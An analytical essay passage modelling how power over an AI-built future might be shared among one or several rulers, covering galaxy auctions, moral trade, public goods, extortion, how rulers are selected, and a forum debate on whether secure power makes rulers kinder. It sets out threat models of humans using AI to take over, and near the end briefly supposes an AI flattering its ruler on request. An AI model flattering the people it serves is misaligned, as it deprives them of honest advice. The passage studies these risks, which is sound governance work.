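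For rulers with equal protected shares, though, this disagreement matters only if adding rulers has a drawback. Without one, five rulers are as good as one on the linear view, so giving any weight to the view that one galaxy is enough makes five better. Suppose instead that dividing space among five rulers wastes a tenth of it. The average outcome then falls from 0.10 to 0.09 on the linear view but rises from 0.10 to 0.41 on the one-galaxy view. Someone who gave the two views equal weight would still prefer five rulers. Someone who gave the linear view more than about 31 times as much weight would prefer one.

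Some arrangements would serve both views well. *Stratified Utopia* proposes a split much like the auction's, with the resources near Earth going to ordinary human values and the distant galaxies to more exotic ones. The essay describes this outcome as both likely and desirable. One reader commented on the essay that many people would probably care about happy beings everywhere, and wouldn't hand almost all of space to values that left such beings out. In that case, the distant galaxies would be divided among several competing visions of the long-term future. It would be easier to agree on how to use the resources near Earth. Forethought notes that a small fraction of all resources could give people with easily satisfied moral views nearly everything they want, and recommends setting that fraction aside.

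### Plenty without power

Even if everyone received a galaxy, a few rulers would still make all the important decisions. 80,000 Hours gives considerable weight to the common-sense judgement that handing the future to a handful of people is wrong. On some philosophical views, justice and a say in political decisions are valuable in themselves, so a future without them is worse however well people live. Some people also see a wide variety of values and ways of life as good for its own sake, and a few rulers might allow much less of it.

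Others value political power only as protection from tyranny, and would see no need for it if a benevolent dictator could guarantee everyone's welfare forever. Such a guarantee is hard to believe, because a secure ruler faces no consequences for breaking a promise, and people who live well because a ruler is kind have no remedy if the ruler loses interest.

Material shares could also shrink gradually. One commenter on *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* fears that the rich would pay for laws forcing poorer people to pay more and more in fees, and thinks a good future requires enough equality for society to keep inequality from growing. A defender of the post agrees that this could happen, but argues that a permanent underclass would be very bad even if its property were secure. Even a slow loss would add up over the lifetimes these institutions might have. A share that shrank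 by 0.1% a year would fall to 37% of its original size after a thousand years, and to two parts in a billion after 20,000.

The objection from injustice counts against rule by a few people, but it is almost as strong against five rulers as against one. Either way, nearly all of the world's eight billion people would have no say. Having five rulers might give some protection if people mistreated by one could move to another's territory, but the rulers would decide whether to let them. An altruist among the five who took the objection seriously could give people control over a fifth of the galaxies as well as their benefits, for example by letting everyone vote on how to use them, but four people whom nobody had chosen would still control the rest.

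## Bargains among rulers who all want more

Five rulers can make agreements about what each does with their own galaxies, however they first divide them. If all five have linear values, none of them will leave a galaxy unused. But one ruler might run their galaxies a little differently to please another, or all five might put resources into something that none of them would support alone. Either kind of agreement could help people outside the group, even if no ruler is an altruist.

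### Trading favours

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines the term as trade that is possible because the parties' moral views differ. In one of his examples, Victoria worries about animals and Paul about global poverty. Paul becomes a vegetarian, and in return Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the trade makes the world better. People with opposite views can trade too. Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher the same amount to one for gun control. The two gifts would roughly cancel out, so both would rather send the combined $2,000 to Oxfam.

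Rulers could do something similar with galaxies. Forethought imagines two people with a galaxy each, one who cares about pleasure and one who cares about freedom. The first could give their galaxy's inhabitants more freedom without reducing their pleasure much, and the second could give theirs more pleasure without restricting them much.

If both rulers have linear values and start with equal shares, a deal can at most double what each achieves. Without a deal, each has half the galaxies and gets nothing from the other half, so each achieves 50% of what they could with all of them. A deal can raise that to 100% at most. To come close, they would have to fill all the galaxies with something that both consider almost ideal. If the best mixture is worth 60% as much to each ruler as their own favourite project, using it everywhere raises what each achieves from 50% to 60%. If it is worth only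 40%, they are better off without a deal.

Deep ecologists and animal welfarists might both do better by compromising than by fighting. If they fight, each side's expected value is 50 out of 100. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that they could instead eliminate 60% of the wild animals that suffer, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as many of the insects, and keep the large, majestic ones. Each side might value this at about 60, because each cares about some parts of its goal more than others. If a ruler wants the same kind of mind in every galaxy, no part of that goal matters less than the rest, so there is no easy concession to offer.

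Forethought expects little from trade between rulers with different linear values, and thinks similar values can make trade harder. If Annie and Bob both care about worship but disagree about which god to worship, no single activity satisfies both. Either could more easily make a deal with Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment.

Some rulers might not accept an equal split. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers someone who thinks a happy brain's value grows with the square of its size. Half of all matter would then produce only a quarter of the possible value, so this person would rather fight for an even chance of getting everything. The Center thinks such people are rare.

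The potential gains from trade grow with the number of rulers. Five linear rulers with a fifth of the galaxies each could in principle each get five times the value they would without trade, but only if they found a use for the galaxies that all five considered nearly ideal.

A satiable ruler and a linear one can do much better by swapping nearby resources for distant ones, without looking for a mixture. If each starts with half of every region and the satiable ruler wants only the Milky Way, the swap gives both practically everything they want. The linear ruler only doubles their holdings, but gives up just half a galaxy to do so.

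### Paying for something everyone values

Trade can achieve more if the rulers share a want, even a weak one. A moral public good is something many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for it. Forethought takes the term from Paul Christiano and gives poverty relief in distant countries and an end to factory farming as examples. Among rulers, such a good might be new civilisations of flourishing people.

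Suppose N rulers divide an amount B equally. Each values a unit spent on their own project at 1 and a unit spent on the shared good at m, whoever spends it, and gets nothing from the other rulers' projects. If they all fund their own projects, each gets B/N. If they all fund the shared good, each gets mB. They all gain from switching if mB is more than B/N, so a deal is possible only if N is at least 1/m, and they break even when N equals 1/m.

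| Number of rulers | Smallest m at which a deal is possible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a million |

If N rulers with equal resources all switch from their own first choice to a shared good, which each values a fraction m as much, the value each gets is multiplied by mN. In Forethought's example, a million people own a galaxy each and value copies of themselves a thousand times as much as the shared good. If they all use their galaxies for the shared good instead of copies, each gets a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much, which is a thousandfold gain.

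The argument that adding linear rulers makes no difference can fail when those rulers can bargain. A lone ruler with m at 0.25 spends nothing on the shared good, but five such rulers who can make a deal spend everything on it. Each of the five gains 25%, and all the galaxies go to people who would otherwise never have existed.

But 0.2 is a high threshold for m. If the rulers' own projects are copies of themselves, they must value a galaxy of happy strangers at least a fifth as much as a galaxy of copies. Forethought's best guess is that m lies between one in a million and 1, with each tenfold step equally likely. That implies a 12% chance that m is high enough for a deal among five rulers, 17% among ten and 50% among a thousand. These figures assume that all the rulers have the same m and always make a deal when they would gain from it.

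The ratio may be much less favourable. The ruler who spent $400 on basics and the rest of $100 trillion on simulations valued the simulations five billion times as much as the shared good. Five such rulers would also spend nothing on the shared good. If ten billion people with these values shared the same money and could coordinate, they would spend $100 each on basics and the other $99 trillion on the shared good.

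An altruist in the group makes a deal among the others slightly harder to reach. If one of five rulers would fund the shared good anyway, the other four already benefit from that spending. They gain from a deal among themselves only if m is above 0.25, because four rulers would share the cost instead of five. The altruist could threaten to withhold the money unless they joined in, but the others would have little reason to believe the threat.

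Rulers might also agree on the wrong thing. Forethought mentions punishing wrongdoers too harshly, or leaving huge regions of space as nature reserves. It also points out that people may prefer a narrower deal with those most like themselves. A nationalist who values national benefit 100 times as much as the universal good would rather make a deal with a billion compatriots than with ten billion people worldwide.

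Forethought gives a smaller example of this, with ten people from ten countries. Each values copies of themselves at 1, national glory at 0.8 and hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, at 0.11. If all ten fund hedonium, each gets 1.1 for every unit they contribute, slightly more than the 1 they would get from making copies. Forethought says that with twenty people, two from each country, everyone would prefer to join their compatriot in funding national glory. Its numbers don't support this, because glory would be worth 2 × 0.8, or 1.6, to each person, and hedonium 20 × 0.11, or 2.2. But if ten rulers came from two countries, five from each, glory would be worth 4 to each and hedonium still 1.1. So what a small group agrees to fund may depend more on what its members have in common than on how many there are.

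### When one ruler funds more than five

So far, the rulers' private wants have been linear. If these wants have diminishing returns instead, dividing power among several people can reduce spending on the shared good. Forethought works this out for several types of utility function, of which the simplest is

√x + k√g

Here x is what a ruler spends on their own purposes, g is what all the rulers together spend on the shared good, and k measures how much each ruler cares about the shared good. One more unit of private spending adds 1/(2√x) to a ruler's utility, and one more unit of the shared good adds k/(2√g). A lone ruler moves resources between the two until these gains are equal, which happens when g is k² times x.

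Five rulers who don't coordinate each make the same calculation, counting what the others already contribute. They stop contributing when g is k² times one ruler's private spending. Since all five spend privately, g is only k²/5 times their total private spending.

If the five rulers agree to contribute equally, each unit a ruler gives up adds five units to the shared good. The best contribution then makes 1/(2√x) equal to 5k/(2√g), so g is 25k² times one ruler's private spending, or 5k² times total private spending. For N rulers, the ratio of shared to total private spending is k²/N without a deal and k²N with one. The table gives the share of all resources that goes to the shared good when k is 0.1.

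| Number of rulers | Without a deal | With a deal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 50% |

Without a deal, the five rulers do worse than one ruler would, because one person's private wants take fewer resources to satisfy than five people's. A lone ruler with everything already has most of the enjoyment that resources can provide, so another galaxy adds little. A ruler with a fifth as much would get about 2.2 times as much enjoyment from that galaxy, and so is less willing to give it up.

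Whether five rulers are better than one for the shared good therefore depends on how likely the five are to make a deal. In this example, they fund more of it on average than one ruler would if the chance of a deal is above about 17%. The chance could be lower than that, because the deal would make each of them only about 1.6% better off by their own standards, and rulers who distrusted each other might not think it worth making.

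Assuming a square root also favours the group. The same calculation works if private and shared spending both have diminishing returns at another rate, set by an exponent e that is 0.5 for a square root and 1 for a logarithm. Without a deal, the ratio of shared to private spending is always 1/N of the ratio under one ruler, while with a deal it is N^(1/e − 1) times the ratio under one ruler.

| Exponent | Five rulers without a deal, compared with one | Five rulers with a deal, compared with one |
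|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (square root) | 0.2 times | 5 times |
| 1 (logarithm) | 0.2 times | The same |
| 2 | 0.2 times | 0.45 times |

With logarithmic values (an exponent of 1), even a perfect deal among five rulers only raises spending on this kind of shared good to what one ruler would have spent. With a higher exponent, they spend less than that. The exponent for ordinary spending is usually estimated at 1 or somewhat higher. If that also held for galaxies, dividing power among more people would not increase spending on the shared good.

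Forethought notes that neither the number of rulers nor a deal between them would make a difference if rulers instead gave away a fixed share of what they had, as people's charitable giving today suggests they might.

The difference between one ruler and five almost disappears if private wants are fully satiable and the shared want is linear. Forethought's example is

min(1, x) + kg

where k is above 0 but below 1. A lone ruler spends one unit privately, gets nothing from a second, and leaves B − 1 for the shared good. If Nk is below 1, N rulers all fill their own wants first, even if they can make a deal, and leave B − N. If the unit is a galaxy, one ruler leaves all but one of about 20 billion galaxies and five rulers leave all but five. Even a million rulers would use only 0.005% of the total for themselves. They would need no agreement to fund the shared good either, since they would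 have nothing else to do with the rest.

The opposite combination, a linear private want and a shared want with diminishing returns, is more relevant to people already living on Earth. Rulers who always want more galaxies for themselves might all like Earth to be a good place to live, without needing it to be very large. With the function x + k√g, where x is what a ruler keeps and g is the total spent on the shared good, a lone ruler spends k²/4 on the shared good, however much they own. Five rulers who don't coordinate spend the same amount in total, because each stops once the total reaches that level. With a deal, they spend 25 times as much. So if a lone ruler would set aside one solar system for everyone else, five rulers would set aside 25 with a deal and still only one without it.

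Forethought also considers why a lone ruler, with nobody to bargain with, might fund shared goods. The universe may contain huge numbers of unreachable decision-makers who think in similar ways. Some decision theorists hold that your choice is then evidence about what they will choose, so if a ruler funds something that all of them value, many of the others probably do too, and the ruler benefits from what they create. If the ruler makes copies of themselves instead, the others probably make copies of their own, which are worth nothing to this ruler. A ruler who accepted this argument, called evidential cooperation in large worlds, would have a strong reason to fund shared goods, almost regardless of how many other rulers there were on Earth. But it relies on a disputed theory of rational choice and on guesses about minds that nobody can observe, so it would be unwise to count on a dictator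 accepting it.

### Keeping the bargain

Every ruler would like to spend their own resources on themselves while the others fund the shared good. Suppose five linear rulers have 20 units each and m is 0.3. If all of them fund the shared good, each gets 0.3 × 100, or 30. If one keeps their 20 units, that ruler gets 20 plus 0.3 × 80, or 44, and the other four get 24 each. The four still get more than the 20 they would each have without a deal, so they have reason to continue, and the fifth has reason to hold out.

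This temptation goes away if the deal only works when all five rulers contribute. With m at 0.22, five contributors get 22 each, but four would get only 17.6 each and would do better funding their own projects. A ruler who pulled out would therefore end the deal and drop from 22 to 20. The rulers could create the same incentive at a higher m by signing a contract that takes effect only if all five join, as long as the other four would really abandon the deal if one refused.

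Such contracts are much harder to agree on in large groups, because somebody will nearly always refuse. Forethought models a contract that takes effect if 90% of people sign, so that one refusal can't stop it. Each person then hopes that enough others will sign. With 1,000 people and m at 1%, the contract goes through about a third of the time. With 100 million people and m at 0.001%, the chance is 0.001%, even though everyone would get $900 worth of value for each dollar they paid. Forethought thinks a government that taxes everyone is currently the best answer. A handful of rulers could more easily get everyone to sign, but their m is less likely to be high enough for a deal to be worth signing.

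Advanced technology might help enforce bargains. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make contracts that nobody can break. But advanced technology might also allow a new kind of free-riding, in which rulers alter their own minds so that they no longer care about the shared good. Anyone designing a deal would then leave them out, since they would certainly refuse to contribute, and the good they used to want would exist anyway. If every ruler did this, nobody would be left to fund it.

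Distance makes cheating easier to hide. The Center on Long-Term Risk asks what would stop whoever controls a distant galaxy from destroying the inspectors sent to check on it. It suggests settling people from every faction in each galaxy so that they can keep one another in check, or agreeing on a compromise before the first probes leave and sending the same plan everywhere. The Center doubts that either arrangement would last forever, since minds that keep learning for billions of years may not keep their original goals.

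*Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (Pelc 2025) provides the best direct evidence on whether people would accept moral trades. It is an early draft based on two survey experiments with about 4,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. The trades resembled Rebecca and Christopher's: opponents on party politics or abortion would both give up donations to their own side and fund a neutral cause instead. Large majorities were open to this. Their main practical worry was whether they could trust the other side, followed by discomfort at treating principles as something to trade.

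The details of the study are less encouraging for rulers than its main result. People with stronger views were less willing to trade. Pelc also found that a more committed opponent didn't make a deal more attractive, although in theory there is more to gain from stopping one. Someone who has fought their way to a share of the world may well have stronger views than the average respondent, and would also be giving up much more than a donation.

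Bargaining also creates opportunities for extortion. Forethought describes a case in which Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob hands over resources. Even if Bob gives in, he has fewer resources left for what he values. Altruists are particularly vulnerable because they care about what happens in other people's galaxies and may be unwilling to make such threats themselves. The problem can be worse when rulers all value the same thing, because they can all be threatened with its opposite.

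A lone ruler has nobody to extort, so this danger arises only when there are at least two rulers. It could outweigh the gains from all the deals discussed so far if suffering counts for more than happiness, or takes far fewer resources to produce. In either case, rulers who used even a small fraction of all resources to carry out threats could destroy most of the value of the future. Rulers could try to ban threats before they settled space, but Forethought isn't sure that people with very different values would agree on such a ban, or that it would last.

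## Who the rulers would be and how alike

The calculations so far have mostly treated rulers as people picked at random from humanity, with unrelated values. Real rulers would take power by staging a coup or by growing a company until nobody could stop it, and most people would never try either. Those who succeeded might care less about others than the average person does. They might also be very alike, because people who take power together usually already know one another.

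### How selection changes the odds

Suppose 10% of candidates for power are altruists, but an altruist is a fifth as likely to get it as a non-altruist. Out of 1,000 candidates, the 100 altruists together have the same chance as 20 of the others. The chance p that a given ruler is an altruist is then 20/920, or about 2%, instead of 10%. With five rulers, this lowers the chance of having at least one altruist from 41% to 10%, and it takes 24 rulers to bring it back to 41%.

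Having more rulers can't fully make up for selection when altruists have to bid against rivals. The table shows the altruists' expected share of distant galaxies in the auction if altruists and rivals each start as 10% of candidates.

| Number of rulers | No selection | Altruists a fifth as likely to rule | Rivals also twice as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 34% | 8% | 6% |
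| 10 | 45% | 13% | 8% |
| 100 | 50% | 17% | 9% |

In the middle column, selection leaves five rivals for every altruist, so altruists can't expect more than a sixth of the galaxies, no matter how large the group gets.

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Forethought's Tom Davidson gives a reason to expect this kind of selection. He argues that people differ enormously in how moral they are, and that those willing to take over the world are more likely to have the "dark triad" traits of narcissism, Machiavellianism (a manipulative outlook) and psychopathy (which involves a lack of empathy and remorse). The essay is a rough research note and offers no data on how strong the selection would be.

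Davidson also weakens the case for strong selection by arguing that whether somebody seizes power depends heavily on their respect for the law and for other people's freedom, and only partly on their long-run goals. An altruist who cares only about results has as much reason to take over as a selfish person. So a coup might mostly exclude scrupulous people, including both altruists and people who just wanted a quiet life.

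Easily satisfied people may have the least reason to seek power. Someone who wants one comfortable planet gains little from ruling the world and risks a great deal, while someone with linear values stands to gain billions of galaxies. If altruists and rivals were both five times as likely to take power as easily satisfied people, p and q would each rise from 10% to 28%. Altruists' expected share would then be 28% under one ruler and 49% under five. Altruists do better than they would without selection, but going from one ruler to five less than doubles their share, whereas without selection it more than triples it.

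How a person gains power probably affects which of these patterns applies. A secret coup requires someone who can deceive colleagues for years. A company that grows to dominate the economy might be run by someone who never broke a law but wanted to keep winning long after getting rich. Either way, selection starts before AI is involved, because the people in a position to attempt a takeover have already competed for high office or for control of a large company.

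### Rulers who resemble one another

Suppose there is a 50% chance that five rulers all share one type because they come from the same circle, and that otherwise their types are independent. If they all share a type, they act like a single ruler, and altruists' expected share is 10%. If their types are independent, it is 34%. The average is 22%, so the chance that all five are alike halves the gain from having five rulers instead of one.

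It can be more useful to count camps than people. If everyone in a camp shares the same values, and different camps have independent values, then the number of camps replaces the number of rulers in the formula. Fifty rulers split between two camps do no better than two rulers with independent values, and worse than three. A group of executives from one AI company would be close to a single camp, because they chose one another as colleagues, read much the same things and probably joined for similar reasons. Executives from five rival companies would count as more than one camp, but perhaps fewer than five, since people in the same industry may have a lot in common. A mixture of company executives, generals and politicians from different countries would probably be more varied still.

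Rulers from different camps could still be alike in the way that matters most: five people who each fought to the top of a different organisation might disagree about religion and economics but all love power. If altruists were a fifth as likely as other candidates to succeed, the five rulers would give altruists an expected share of 8%, even if the rulers' values were fully independent. Five identical rulers not selected for ambition would give them 10%.

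A uniform group could also be uniformly good. If a company's leaders all shared the same values, and there was a 30% chance that those values were altruistic, a coup by five of them would give altruists an expected share of 30%. That is nearly as much as they would get from five independent rulers who each had the usual 10% chance of being an altruist. But outsiders would have to judge in advance that this company was unusually altruistic, and every company planning a coup would presumably claim to be. Drawing rulers from several camps is more useful to someone who can't tell which camp to trust.

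### How people divide money they could keep

Economists have studied generosity with the dictator game, in which one person receives some money and decides how much of it, if any, to give to a stranger who has no say. Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-study of more than a hundred papers found that people gave away 28% on average. About 36% gave nothing, 17% gave exactly half and 5% gave everything. Most of the others gave less than half.

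If rulers divided galaxies as these people divided money, outsiders would do very well. More than 99% of groups of five would include someone who gave something. If we count only people who gave everything away, p would be about 5%, and 23% of groups of five would include one.

The game overstates generosity, though. Giving falls by about half when even the experimenters can't tell who gave what. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, reports that Zhang and Ortmann reanalysed Engel's data in 2014 and found most of the results robust. However, they found that people were substantially less generous when the dictator could take money from the stranger as well as give it, where Engel had reported no significant effect. A real ruler could always take what the rest of the world owned.

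In the dictator game, the stakes are usually a few dollars and experimenters assign the role of dictator by chance. The game therefore provides some evidence about ordinary people's impulses, but none about people who would fight for the role.

People who have made or kept a great fortune are closer to that kind of person. Forbes' *Najbogatijih 400 Amerikanaca doniralo svega 4,4 posto bogatstva* (2026), from the magazine's Bosnian edition, reports that the 400 richest Americans have given away at least $366 billion over their lifetimes, or 4.4% of their wealth. Forbes calculates each person's share by dividing lifetime gifts by those gifts plus current wealth. The overall figure was 5% in 2024 and 4.6% in 2025. It fell again in 2026 because the group's wealth grew by 21%, faster than its giving.

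Giving varies very widely around the average. Nearly 80% of the 400 have given less than 5%, more than 40% have given less than 1%, and about 45 people have given nothing or almost nothing. The investor George Soros has given 74%, the largest share on the list, and Warren Buffett has given 33.5%. If an altruist is someone who devotes most of their resources to others, very few people on the list have behaved like one so far.

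Forbes counts only money that has reached charities, which leaves out pledges and the billions in private foundations. Some gifts are also secret. A broader count gives a similar result. Fortune (2025) put billionaires' donations and pledges over the previous decade at about $185 billion, or 3.25% of their wealth.

Promises to give away wealth are a poor guide to whether people do it. In 2010, Buffett and Bill and Melinda French Gates started the Giving Pledge, whose signers promise at least half of their fortunes to charity during their lives or in their wills. According to another Fortune article (2025), the only living Americans who signed that year and have given away half are one couple, Laura and John Arnold. Of 22 American signers who have died, eight had met the pledge by the time of their deaths.

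The same figures are much more encouraging for people who would be content with a small share. One percent of the reachable galaxies would be 200 million galaxies. Just under 60% of the richest Americans have given away at least 1% of their wealth, so a single ruler drawn at random from the list would have about a 60% chance of being that generous. If five rulers were drawn at random, the chance that at least one would be that generous is 99%. If there were an even chance that all five were alike, that figure would fall to about 79%.

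But this assumes rulers would give away the same share of their galaxies as they now give of their dollars. They might give more, because they would run out of things to buy for themselves. They might give less, because today's donors get tax relief and public gratitude, and a ruler could get the gratitude without giving anything.

Some of the people most likely to help control advanced AI have already said what they intend to do with their money. Asharq Al-Awsat's *لماذا تخلى مليارديرات «تعهُّد العطاء» عن خطة لوارن بافيت للتبرع بمعظم ثرواتهم؟* (2026), an Arabic report based on CNN's coverage, says that Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, signed the Giving Pledge in 2024. His co-founder Greg Brockman hasn't signed. Neither has Dario Amodei, head of its rival Anthropic, but he and his co-founders have said they plan to give away 80% of their stakes in the company. That would make them far more generous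 than nearly everyone on the Forbes list. But giving away shares doesn't necessarily mean giving up control, and nobody has made a comparable promise about political power.

### What leaders are like, and what power does to them

People with more psychopathic traits were only slightly more likely to become leaders, according to a 2019 meta-analysis of 92 samples by Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé. The correlation was about 0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Leaders with more of these traits were also slightly less effective than other leaders.

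A weak correlation can still matter a great deal when very few people are selected. Suppose rulers come from the top one in a million people, ranked by how strongly their qualities push them towards power. If altruism has a correlation of −0.07 with that ranking and both follow bell curves, the rulers would be about a third of a standard deviation less altruistic than average, and about 5% of them would meet a standard of altruism that 10% of the population meets. With a correlation of −0.15, about 2% would meet it, as in the earlier example. The assumption that altruists are a fifth as likely to rule is therefore stronger than the leadership data suggest, but not vastly stronger.

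This calculation extrapolates far beyond the data. Most people in these samples led ordinary teams, and a trait that helps someone become a department manager may not help them take over a country. People with low psychopathy scores also aren't necessarily altruists.

Other experiments have tested whether power itself makes people more selfish. In a 2015 study, Samuel Bendahan and colleagues had participants act as leaders who decided how much they and their followers earned. Leaders could increase their own pay by choosing options that left the group as a whole worse off. In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders did this more often if they had more followers or more options to choose from. In the second, with 240 participants, people who scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but they too behaved worse as they used their power.

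Wealth seems to have a different effect, or none. Some early laboratory studies suggested that richer people behave less ethically. James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Jan Stoop tested this outside the laboratory by misdelivering letters to randomly chosen rich and poor households, which they identified by property value. The rich households returned considerably more of the letters. Returning a letter takes little effort, but a poor family may have more urgent things to worry about, so the result fits the idea that comfort makes small kindnesses easier.

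Davidson similarly argues that people with dark traits often do harm because it gets them something, and that a world leader with very advanced technology and material plenty would have fewer reasons to mistreat anyone. Someone who behaved terribly while gaining power might therefore behave better once that power was secure. The argument does not cover harm that a person enjoys for its own sake.

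### Does secure power make people kinder?

In 2026, two writers on the forum LessWrong debated what would happen if powerful AI obeyed one person or a few. Seth Herd was cautiously optimistic, and a user called cousin_it was not. They exchanged private drafts for about a month, revising them roughly ten times to answer each other, and still disagreed.

Herd thinks most people feel more goodwill than ill will towards others, and argues that rulers are cruel mostly because of fear and competition. A monarch who lost the throne could expect to be tortured and killed along with his family, so even a decent one had reasons to strike first. On this view, fighting for power corrupts people more than holding it does. No ruler has ever been truly secure, but one with a loyal superintelligent AI and no rivals would be, and Herd expects such a person to become kinder over decades or centuries.

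He adds that much of the suffering under dictators came from ignorance, because officials told rulers what they wanted to hear. In the Soviet Union, a regional party chief promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals to keep the promise that production collapsed in later years. A capable AI adviser would have predicted this. Greed caused much of the remaining suffering. Herd describes Russian nobles as selfish towards their serfs but seldom sadistic, and some of the worst abuses happened when a noble facing ruin demanded more from his serfs to avoid it. Treating serfs well cost nobles money, but a ruler with an AI workforce could make everyone richer than a king by telling the AIs to do it.

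Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome under one secure ruler at 90% to 99%, though he stresses how uncertain he is. He is less hopeful about several people with separate AI systems, because they would still fear each other. He thinks a small cooperative group controlling a single AI would probably be safer than one person, because it would be harder for one exceptionally bad member to get everything.

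cousin_it argues that history shows people suffer more as the gap in power between them and their rulers grows. Leopold II of Belgium was good to Belgians while being horrible to the Congolese, so his character alone can't explain how he treated either group. Herd replies that Leopold wanted Congolese rubber, and that an AI-backed ruler wouldn't need anyone's labour. cousin_it had anticipated this objection, pointing out that the early United States had little need for Native Americans' labour and that this didn't protect them. A ruler rich enough to be generous to favourite creatures might also prefer to design new ones.

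Native Americans had land that settlers wanted, so the example fits rulers with linear values better than rulers with satiable ones. Herd seems to have satiable rulers in mind, since he asks how many galaxies one person can enjoy alone. His argument that weak goodwill is enough also fails for a ruler whose values are all linear, because that ruler would give nothing to their second-favourite cause.

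The two also imagine different periods. Herd imagines a settled future of abundance, in which even 1% of a vastly larger economy would make ordinary people richer than anyone has ever been. cousin_it doubts that this future would arrive while several rulers were competing, because competition can use up any amount of resources and a ruler who refuses to compete loses. The rulers who spent least on ordinary people would then win. He also points to homelessness that rich societies could easily prevent today, and thinks we should expect people to be no better than they have been so far.

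Another commenter doubted that safety leads to moral growth at all. People often improve themselves because something in their lives feels wrong and distractions have stopped working. A ruler whose AI supplied better and better distractions might never reach that stage. The commenter doubted that a three-year-old who got everything they asked for, and met difficulty only when they requested it, would grow into a good adult. A ruler might someday ask the AI to make them wiser, but might first ask for another change to their mind that prevented this.

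Herd expects that most people, after enough reflection, would want others to be free and happy while keeping plenty for themselves. The same commenter compares this to a Christian's inability to imagine anyone living forever without trying God. The objection is fair, since Herd offers no evidence about where centuries of reflection lead and admits that nobody has any.

These experiments don't settle the matter. Leaders in Bendahan and colleagues' study had no rivals and nothing to fear from their followers, yet more power still made them more selfish, which counts against fear being the main cause. But the leaders held power only for an afternoon and could still use the money. The returned letters mildly support Herd's view.

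In the auction model, a single secure ruler would do better than the five independent rulers in the earlier example only if security raised the chance of the ruler ending up an altruist above 34%, or above 22% if there were an even chance of the five all being alike. Herd's optimism doesn't quite amount to claiming that security would have this large an effect, because he counts a future as good if everyone lives well, even if the ruler keeps a great deal.

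Five rulers could also be secure if each had a share that the others couldn't take. Herd's argument would then be a better case for protecting shares than for having one ruler. He and cousin_it agree that both options they debated are bad. Each would prefer that nobody built AI this powerful, or that it followed human morality instead of particular people's orders.

### Wanting more than the others

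Competition can change what rulers want as well as how they behave. Economists call a good positional if its value to its owner depends on how it compares, in amount or quality, with what other people have. A ruler who wants one galaxy is easy to satisfy, but two rulers who each want one more galaxy than the other can't both be satisfied.

Suppose a ruler values their first galaxy at 1 and gets no direct value from any others. They also get up to 0.1 from status, in proportion to their share of all the galaxies that rulers have claimed, and lose one billionth with each claim. A lone ruler claims only one galaxy, because it already gives them the full 0.1 from status. Two such rulers each keep claiming until another galaxy would add less from status than the claim takes away, which happens at 25 million each. Both end up worse off than if both had stopped at one, because their status is the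 same but each has lost value on millions of extra claims.

| Number of rulers | Galaxies claimed in total |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 50 million |
| 5 | 80 million |
| 10 | 90 million |

Nearly all of the increase comes with the second ruler. If claims cost a hundredth as much, two rulers would take 5 billion of the roughly 20 billion galaxies, and five would take 8 billion. Even a modest interest in status can therefore make easily satisfied rulers bid for distant space, and the case for several rulers depends on their not doing so.

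In the AI Prospects essay on abundance and rivalry, Drexler accepts that concern for relative status makes it harder to align people's goals. He thinks abundance reduces the problem to some degree, since everyone can have a high standard of living even when fortunes are very unequal. That would reassure people on Earth more than it would reassure an altruist hoping to gain galaxies by giving up little in return.

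Status doesn't have to depend on territory, though. Rulers might compete to be the most admired, and Herd thinks the simplest way for a ruler with superintelligent help to win admiration is to give people what they want. If rulers compared themselves by how much good they had done, competition would make each of them give more than they would alone. Forbes has graded the very rich on their giving every year since 2020, but the proportion with one of the two lowest grades is now the highest it has been, so the grades don't seem to have shamed many of them into giving. Grades might matter more to people who had nothing left to gain from money.

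### Holding more for safety

Rulers with no interest in status might still want more because they fear one another. Suppose a ruler needs T galaxies to live on, and for defence needs an extra amount equal to a fraction r of whatever a single rival holds. Two identical rulers will each want

T/(1 − r)

If defenders need a fifth as much as attackers (r = 0.2), each ruler wants 1.25 times T and then stops. At r = 0.9, each wants ten times T. If r is 1 or more, no amount makes both feel safe, so two rulers will keep claiming galaxies until none are left, even if their tastes are perfectly satiable.

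Larger groups make this worse if each ruler has to prepare for all the others to attack together. With N rulers, each wants T/(1 − r(N − 1)). At r = 0.2, each wants 1.25 times T with two rulers and 5 times T with five, and with six, no finite amount is enough. Defences good enough to keep two rulers content could therefore fail to keep six content. If rulers worried only about their strongest rival, the number of others would make no difference.

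Drexler thinks defence can be made stable even between actors with very unequal resources, so that what one of them owns need not threaten another, though he says the topic needs much more investigation. If he is right, r is small, and a modest number of satiable rulers can stay satiable. Herd is more pessimistic because AI might keep inventing new weapons, and it seems unlikely to him that defenders would be able to counter each of them. A lone ruler would have no rivals but might still fear that some would emerge.

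### Arguing with equals

Other rulers could also improve what each ruler wants. Forethought hopes that equals would challenge ideas that a dictator's dependents would only praise. Herd doubts that a dictator would lack honest advice. He argues that an AI clever enough to run the world would know when it was flattering someone and would do so only on request. A ruler who had told an AI to soften its criticism would remember doing so, which would make self-deception harder than it ordinarily is.

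cousin_it thinks rulers would choose flattery from the start. They have always wanted yes-men, and he cites the US government's demand that Anthropic's AI not restrict what it does as a sign that they will want the same from AI. Herd concedes that leaders tend to collect flatterers and avoid people who raise uncomfortable questions, and that this could lead them to ask for a flattering AI. An equal with an independent share of power is harder to switch off.

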